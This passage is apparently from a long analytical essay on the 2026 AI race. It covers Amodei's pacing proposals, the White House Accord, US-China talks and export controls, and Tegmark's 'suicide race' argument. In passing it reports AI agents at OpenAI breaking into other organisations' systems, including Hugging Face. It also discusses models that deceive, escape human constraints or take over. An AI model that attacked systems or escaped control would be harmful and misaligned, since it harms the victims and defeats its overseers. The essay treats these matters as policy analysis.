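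In a similar case in September, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access its own employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

Amodei concedes that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to pull the others up, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this the main objection, arguing that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic induces its rivals to do both. That might be a fair trade if Anthropic's standards were good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company does not have to be first for the strategy to work. Amodei agrees, but thinks it works less well from behind.

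Nobody has measured which effect is larger. In one scenario of Gan's model, all three companies would have to spend roughly five times as much on safety to undo the harm done by adding the third. This illustrates why a careful newcomer has to change its rivals' behaviour as well as its own.

The race to the top should work best for practices that attract staff without slowing development much, such as hosting evaluators. It should work less well for slowing down, because a rival that doesn't do the same gets ahead. This may be why Amodei, who still defends the strategy, now wants legislation too.

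A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose a company believes that fast development has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in anybody else's. Leaving the race then looks like a bad bet, even though a 20% chance of disaster is extremely alarming. Tan calls this reasoning the Saviour's Trap. The leaders of OpenAI or xAI can make the same calculation with estimates favouring their own companies, and outsiders have no good way to check any of these estimates.

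### From the July statement to the Accord

In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that industry and governments would have the option of buying time. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

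John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, each hunter has to know that the others want the stag, and that they know he wants it too. A public list of 1,171 names helps create this shared knowledge, though a company cannot tell from it whether its rivals would keep an agreement.

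On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a more specific warning in an essay called *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own "as needed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026), but he thought broader interventions were required.

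According to Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki regards defence against other people's AI as the main remaining argument for scaling, and is ultimately counting on automated researchers to solve alignment. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) (roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us"), finds both positions incoherent. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models is becoming less reliable, yet he proposes to build an AI researcher that people may not understand either. And a company that argues it must be the fastest while everyone should go slower can do only the first of these on its own.

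The commentary's last point is too strong. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a company can act on the second half too. But "as needed" lets OpenAI decide when the need has arisen, while its rivals are only weeks away.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving systems that might be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Parekh. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic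 did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he disagreed with Coxon about the company, which he believed was trying its best.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models show such behaviour, and he thought an extra year or two spent studying it could greatly reduce the risk.

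He proposed to get that time in three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company hosts embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

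Anthropic adopted the first step at once. That step is close to what Fudenberg and Koh suggest for keeping a common pace, if the evaluators are allowed to tell rival companies what they learn. Amodei ranks possible agreements under the third step by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest.

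By the middle of the month, Altman and Elon Musk had both said that AI development needed to slow down. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down, according to a Google scientist's comment on the July statement. But someone who wants the option of slowing down can still go as fast as possible today, and a chief executive who supports a slowdown for everyone has not promised one at his own company.

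The government responded by letting the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. An order that Trump signed the same day makes "Super Intelligence" the government's name for all AI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of protection in the two-page accord. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's endorsement may make these meetings less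 risky legally, though a voluntary accord cannot change competition law.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The companies set 31 December as the deadline for each to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

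### What Anthropic's delays buy

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, described steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for others. The company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January or later. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. It would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve the next ones, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

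In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would let the government block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. It would also impose an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.

A single wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose the current model makes research three times as fast as people could manage alone, and the new one would make it 3.3 times as fast. Over a 14-day wait, the company loses 14 × 0.3, or 4.2, days' worth of unaided progress, which it could make in about 1.3 days with the new model. If the new model would instead make research six times as fast, the same wait would delay progress by seven days. Waiting therefore slows research more when each model is a big improvement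 on the last. If a company waits after every new model, the delays add up and can total more than the length of any one wait.

The AI Futures Project assessed the proposals with its own, much more detailed model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median delays to the full automation of AI research and to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

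| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland's 14-day figures assume that the wait applies throughout the takeoff. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The ranges around all the medians are wide, and both sets of estimates come from one model, so an error in it would affect both. Still, even the five-month figure is less than half the shorter delay Amodei hoped for in September, which was a year.

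Lifland disagrees with Amodei more fundamentally about how much time is needed. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he mentions international agreements only briefly. Lifland and his colleagues expect that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so they think a domestic slowdown is probably not enough.

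The estimates differ most from Amodei's description for the six-week delay to pretraining. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race, and Google was about six weeks behind the leaders in October. Lifland estimates from his modelling that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Both can be right, because they are measuring different things. Releasing a model six weeks late may lose Anthropic a good deal of business but do little to postpone the danger, because research continues during the delay and the later training run can use whatever the researchers have learned. Slowing the field was not the delay's main purpose, and six weeks of work on security could be worth far more than two or three days of extra time.

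One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether even the six-week pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that employees would expose a fake pause, and a third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Outsiders cannot settle this from an essay, but the evaluators now working inside Anthropic could if the company lets them publish their findings.

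### The charge of self-interest

Critics have a simpler explanation, which is that the leading companies want the race to stop while they are winning. The Chinese commentary published by Huxiu argues that third-party audits, compulsory standards and international coordination use the law to protect the leaders' market position, and that a follower who slows down will never catch up. Audits also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a slowdown agreed among the leaders would save them the expense of competing with one another. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, collected the complaints about the July statement, including accusations of regulatory capture (bending rules to favour the companies they are meant to restrain) and virtue signalling. It found merit in all of them, but welcomed the argument as a sign that people were paying attention.

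Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on which companies it restricts. A waiting period that covers only new frontier models slows the leaders and lets the others catch up. Chinese companies have more reason to suspect that a slowdown would protect the leaders, because Amodei also wants to keep the export controls that limit their supply of chips.

The details of Amodei's proposals do not fit the charge very well either. A company seeking protection from regulators would usually want one weak national law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm merely by complying with it. He also wants the government to be able to stop Anthropic's own training runs. He may expect Anthropic to do well under such rules, but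 they would apply to it as strictly as to any other company.

The lobbying record is more damaging to OpenAI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. But those efforts also conflict with the idea that leading companies want audits in order to keep competitors out, because they suggest that OpenAI expected compulsory audits mainly to be a burden.

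Some people also suspect that warnings about AI are a kind of advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Sam's newsletter presents the companies' admissions about rogue models as either publicity stunts or evidence of careless security. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence either way, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk to investors. Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as marketing, since he left the industry and accused his own employer of gambling with people's lives. In any case, a company can profit from a true warning, so its motives don't show how large the danger is.

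The remaining complaint is that the companies are asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. One reply, based on the models of racing, is that a company that stops completely on its own bears all the losses from stopping but removes only part of the danger. That reply doesn't explain everything the companies have failed to do. On the day OpenAI's president signed the Accord, The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. OpenAI could have acted on its staff's warnings without a rival's agreement or a change in the law.

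## Why the United States and China each cite the other

Competition at home explains why one American company won't slow down alone, but not why the US government doesn't make all of them slow down. American politicians usually justify that by pointing to China. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. Chinese commentators see American talk of slowing down as an attempt to hold China back. Qi (2026) collected several such reactions in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the state-backed Global Times. One trade researcher, Zhou Mi, said that Americans expect other countries to treat the United States the way it would treat them.

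### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named this kind of trap the security dilemma in 1950. A state that feels unsafe builds weapons to protect itself. Its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are only for protection, so it builds weapons too, and the first state concludes that it was right to worry. Both spend more and feel less safe, even if neither wanted to attack.

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that two conditions affect how severe the security dilemma is. If defending is easier than attacking, a state can protect itself without frightening others. If defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, a state can show its intentions by what it builds, such as a fortress, which can't be used to invade. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and states can't tell the two kinds of preparation apart.

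Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. The same chips can train a model for hospitals or for cyberattacks, and a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them. Nobody knows yet whether stronger AI will favour attackers, but someone who expects the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage already believes that it will.

This reasoning assumes that both states mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants to dominate, arming against it is sensible and restraint is dangerous. Jervis called the first situation a spiral and contrasted it with deterrence. Reassurance helps in a spiral but does harm where deterrence is needed. Much of the American debate about China and AI is over which situation the United States is in.

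### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the case for deterrence in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and to reach superintelligence soon afterwards. Superintelligence would produce new weapons and new ways of disabling old ones. He thought a lead of a year or two might be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. He believed China could still win by building power stations and data centres faster and stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American companies.

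Aschenbrenner also argued for speed on safety grounds. In his view, a country with a two-year lead could stop when something looks wrong without much risk of being overtaken, and a two-month lead is too short for that.

This reflects a fear of permanent authoritarian rule. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. AI systems loyal to one ruler could watch every citizen and enforce every order. Revolts and coups would become far harder, and the regime might never end. Some people therefore consider this outcome comparable to extinction. But an American president or company with the same systems would need just as few people to stay in power, so the danger is as much a reason to put checks on the winner as to win the race.

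In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei responded to this fear with an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its aims. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually do better by giving up the contest and accepting the same offer. Tegmark objects that the coalition could not control the AI it had built.

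Even if AI can be controlled, the entente has another weakness. An adversary that can see the plan knows its position will get worse every year, so it has a reason to steal models, sabotage data centres or start a conflict while it still can. Amodei's offer of shared benefits is meant to reduce that temptation, but it works only if the adversary believes that a coalition with overwhelming superiority would keep its promise.

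How much the fear of authoritarian rule justifies depends on how it compares with losing control. With the values from the earlier table, where L is what a rival's controlled victory is worth, the threshold for racing against a racer is 2L/(100 + L):

| Value of a rival's controlled victory (L) | Race against a racing rival if two racers keep at least this share of one racer's chance of control |
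|---|---|
| 40 (bad but bearable) | 57% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 0 (as bad as losing control) | Any chance at all |
| Below 0 (worse than losing control) | Race even with no chance |

Someone in the last row would rather everyone lose control than see the rival succeed. Arthur Compton, by his own account, would have given even a Nazi victory a value above zero. Many people who warn of authoritarian dominance would probably do the same for a rival's success if asked directly. They would then need to estimate the odds of control before concluding that racing is right.

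Fear of Chinese dominance is a strong argument against stopping alone but a weak one against stopping together, provided that each side can check on the other, because L does not affect whether to break a pause that the rival is keeping. The leading country may still dislike a joint pause because the follower could use the time to catch up in chips and electricity.

### What Amodei changed and what he kept

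Amodei once wanted the democracies to scale quickly, and in 2024 he described a bargain in which the adversary would give up competing. By September 2026 he was proposing a pacing plan in which the democracies would slow down together and seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Both sides would accept limits because the technology is dangerous to both.

Amodei kept much of the entente strategy, including the aim of denying China advanced chips. He argued that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States’ lead in AI", and that simply declining to build the technology would hand it to authoritarian powers. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

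The two halves of his position are consistent if the lead is treated as a limit on how long American companies can delay without falling behind. A six-month lead allows about six months of delay, however they use it. Suppose they drop to half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before. The gap closes after 12 months, in which the Americans have made six months' worth of progress, so they have gained six months for safety work. If they stop completely, the gap closes after six months, and they have again gained six months.

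Amodei wanted an extra year or two. With a lead of about half a year, the United States could slow down for only a quarter to a half of that time without falling behind. To get the full year or two, it would have to lengthen its lead, persuade China to slow down too, or accept falling behind. Amodei proposes using export controls to lengthen the lead.

This calculation is rough because it assumes that Chinese companies move at the same speed whatever the Americans do. If they slow down when there is less to learn from the leader, as Gan's work on pauses suggests, a slowdown by the United States alone would gain somewhat more time than calculated.

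### What export controls do

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later. The Trump administration loosened them in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was by then a generation behind Nvidia's best chips.

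Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time also covering chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing chips.

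US export controls on advanced chips have probably slowed Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money. The controls are also one likely reason that the United States has so much more of the world's AI compute than China.

Export controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and once it has one, the controls will stop working. Bessent thinks that is "probably many years" away. The controls also damage trust. China would need the same chips for a superintelligence as it needs for factories and hospitals, so a Chinese official can't tell whether the controls are meant to prevent a catastrophe or to keep China poorer and weaker. They may well be meant to do both, since different American officials support them for different reasons.

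Offering to relax the controls in exchange for limits both sides could verify would help show which purpose matters more. Amodei's critics in Beijing notice that he asks for the controls now and postpones the agreement.

### Is China racing towards AGI?

China is certainly competing in AI. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But the evidence is mixed on whether China is racing towards AGI, which goes beyond wanting a strong AI industry.

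In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. American analysts often translate this as "artificial general intelligence", though it can also mean "general-purpose AI". The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is clearer. It sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, with AI agents and smart devices reaching more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to spread in this way.

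Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, and even several companies spending at that rate would fall far short of the more than $600 billion expected in the United States for 2026.

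Export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so low spending on chips doesn't prove a lack of ambition. The H200 is more revealing, because Chinese companies are allowed to buy it but, according to Bessent, China has placed few orders while it tries to build up its own chip industry. A government that believed the next two years would decide everything would want every H200 it could get. China's apparent preference for self-sufficiency suggests that its leaders are planning for a contest of a decade or more. The few orders could also mean that they don't trust Washington to keep the supply open, or that Chinese companies were renting enough capacity abroad, so they are good evidence against an all-out sprint but not proof.

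Chinese officials have also begun to talk about losing control. In September the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). In November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

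Neither essay commits the government to anything. The Qiushi essay concerns global governance, where China wants more influence, so the warning serves China diplomatically. But a party that puts its hold on power first has an obvious reason to fear a system that nobody can control, whether or not it cares about humanity in general. If Chinese leaders believe what Qiushi printed, they are less likely to want a race than many Americans suppose.

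On this evidence, China is following closely and could decide to race, but its government is not visibly racing towards AGI now. That would not reassure Aschenbrenner, who expected the Communist Party to make extraordinary efforts once it understood what AGI was worth. A secret programme is also possible, as Biopreparat showed. But no evidence could count against this reasoning. The analysts who predicted 500 Soviet missiles also relied on a rival's ability and motive instead of evidence of what the rival was doing.

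### The part that rhetoric plays

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could help create one. They distinguished three dangers. Such talk can make countries suspicious and discourage cooperation, even if nobody is racing. If a real race follows, developers may neglect safety. And a victory could concentrate power dangerously, or lead to conflict as the losing side tries to prevent it.

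Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), after the idea of a race to superintelligence had become common in American policy. He argued that there was little evidence of China taking part in such a race. He also argued that the idea came largely from the United States, where it helped companies resist regulation, and that it could provoke the Chinese effort it described.

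In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. A Chinese planner who read only these documents would have good reason to recommend a similar programme.

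One reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the rivalry would exist whatever people called it. Chinese companies are only months behind and want to catch up, and American companies would still be racing one another. Even a follower with no interest in winning could reach AGI half a year after the leader by doing what had already worked. So even if he is right about China's intentions, Chinese companies might still reach AGI first if the American government slowed American companies for two years.

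But his argument can hold even if the rivalry is real. If China is following rather than racing to lead, the United States has more time to negotiate than talk of a race implies, and it gives up less by trying. Chinese writers can exaggerate in the same way. Qi cites a telecoms expert, Ma Jihua, who says that no company will really slow down and that all of them want others to do so "while they keep running". Anthropic's later delays were small, but they are at least a partial counterexample.

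### A call for restraint that nobody trusted

In his September essay, Amodei called for slower AI development and asked the US government to strengthen chip controls and act against Chinese companies accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial added that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. China's foreign ministry also rejected slowing down, and warned against fear-mongering and vicious competition.

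Amodei's American critics thought he was putting their country's lead at risk, while his Chinese critics thought he was protecting it. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable for what they made, but he too insisted on staying ahead of China.

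The Chinese critics had a point, because Amodei openly wanted to preserve the American lead, and under his plan China would fall further behind before anyone asked for its agreement. They were less convincing when they treated the safety argument as a pretext. Qi supports that reading by citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. A narrow gap gives the leaders a motive for such a pretext, but Qi's charge fits Amodei's proposals no better than Huxiu's similar charge did.

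### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents met three times in 2026 before December. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, their governments agreed to begin new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought such talks would also help the United States gather intelligence about China. That is a legitimate reason for Washington to take part, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little.

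Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the morning of the second meeting, in Washington on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump") reports that Xi said at the White House that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that people must keep control of AI. His remarks come close to describing the security dilemma, but they don't include an offer to slow down.

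The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology and one preposition. The White House wrote that the "Super Intelligence" Dialogue, meaning a dialogue on AI of every kind, would next meet "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

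An incident channel could be valuable in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. If a swarm of American agents escaped and began breaking into Chinese networks, Chinese officials might well take it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning, with technical details they could check, might prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Almost two months later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government would also have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a system, which it might prefer to hide from a rival.

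Expectations for November varied even within the US government. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations but "we don't have anything to announce". Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes him calling the matter a work in progress.

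Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place that month. Rubio's remarks show that officials had talked, and the presidents discussed AI, but no separate session or exchange of testing methods appears in accounts of the summit. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology from that day's talks, which Russia's president also joined.

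Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent, however, said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

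The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, states that Xi called for communication and coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't mention a military commitment. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had already agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle to all major operations would be real progress, but both sides would need to agree on the wording, and neither could easily check what software the other's commanders were using.

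These agreements do not limit how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Each government cites the other as its reason for not slowing down, but in the published accounts of the September and November summits, neither leader offered to slow down if the other did. If Trump was right that both wanted to leave AI where it was, the two governments were closer to deadlock, in which both prefer to carry on, than to a prisoner's dilemma. Better verification alone would not end that deadlock.

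The two leaders may be willing to accept more in private than they say in public. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An offer of mutual limits there, even if refused, would show more about their preferences than anything they said in the autumn.

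## The "hopium" argument, premise by premise

Max Tegmark thinks that if Washington and Beijing both prefer carrying on to a mutual pause, they have misjudged what they are racing towards. He is a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. His essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024) responds to Dario Amodei's entente strategy. "Hopium", internet slang that combines "hope" and "opium", means a comforting hope held without good reason.

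He had already used the phrase "suicide race" in April 2023, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an article that compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. One of the excuses it lists for not deflecting the asteroid is "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". The 2024 essay defines a suicide race as one in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

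Tegmark's argument has six premises:

1. AGI may arrive soon.
2. It will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.
3. AGI that nobody controls would be a disaster for everyone, including whoever built it.
4. If one side pushes ahead, the other will too, and both will cut corners on safety.
5. Those who race expect to keep control.
6. That expectation is unfounded.

He concludes that no party gains by racing.

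### AGI before control

Tegmark supported the first premise mostly with other people's forecasts. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus expected a weak form of AGI in 2027, and Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner had named similar dates. Several well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, thought AGI likely within five to 15 years. Others expected it to take much longer. The premise has held up so far. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here. Tegmark also said that the exact date is irrelevant, because his argument depends only on whether AGI or control comes first.

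Tegmark gives several reasons for expecting AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Engineers built aeroplanes long before they could build a mechanical bird, and in his view companies have likewise found it simpler to build thinking machines than to understand how brains work. Companies also spend far less on control than on capabilities. Most alignment work trains a model not to say harmful things, rather than not to want them, which Tegmark compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to be a hybrid of a language model with memory, databases and other software, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun.

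These reasons show that control was behind in 2024, but not how fast it could catch up. Tegmark's judgement that it is "highly unlikely" to arrive in time therefore rests largely on his own knowledge of the field, where his research group has worked since 2017.

He therefore challenged anyone who disagreed to publish "an actual plan for aligning or controlling a hybrid AGI system". He argues that a company is lying if it claims to have a plan that it is hiding from competitors. A company that loses the race is better off if the winner can control its AGI, so it would want the winner to have the plan.

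That inference is too quick. In a comment under the essay, a reader who worked full-time on alignment said they had avoided promoting a plan partly because they didn't want to speed up the race, and explaining how to align AI agents in enough detail also meant explaining how to build them. A company could honestly keep a plan secret for the same reason.

Several readers took up the challenge. One, Noosphere89, proposed training a model on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values, before or while it becomes capable. The reader who had held back suggested making an agent compare its plans with a set of ethical rules before any major action, and constantly reminding it that it is a cautious assistant. This reader accepted that such a plan is only the beginning of a case for safety.

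Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that the proposal contained no theorems or proofs, "or even quantitative risk bounds". Regulators demand such bounds for less dangerous machines. He says a jet engine's failure rate must be below 0.0001% an hour, and a reactor's meltdown risk below 0.0001% a year. Noosphere89 answered that several imperfect safeguards could together justify high confidence without a formal proof. Another reader doubted the comparison, because engineers can measure an engine's tolerances, while scoring an AI's reliability is like scoring your uncle's honesty.

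Tegmark first asked for a plan, and he got several. He then asked for a numerical guarantee, which nobody offered. A regulator could sensibly demand such a guarantee before approving AGI, but a plan can fall far short of it and still have a fair chance of working.

Suppose a plan gives a developer a 70% chance of keeping control. The remaining 30% risk is 300,000 times the yearly risk limit for a reactor. But 70% is above the 60% threshold in the earlier payoff table, so a party would gain by breaking a pause. To show that nobody gains, Tegmark needs to show that the chance of control is low, not just that nobody has proved it to be high.

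### A disaster for the winner too

Both sides accept much of the third premise. Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that AI smarter than people could take over, and merely predict that they will not lose control of it. In his 2023 article, he explains why the AI would not need to be malicious to take over. People drove the West African black rhino to extinction because they were smarter than the rhinos and had other plans for the animals' habitats and horns, not because they hated them.

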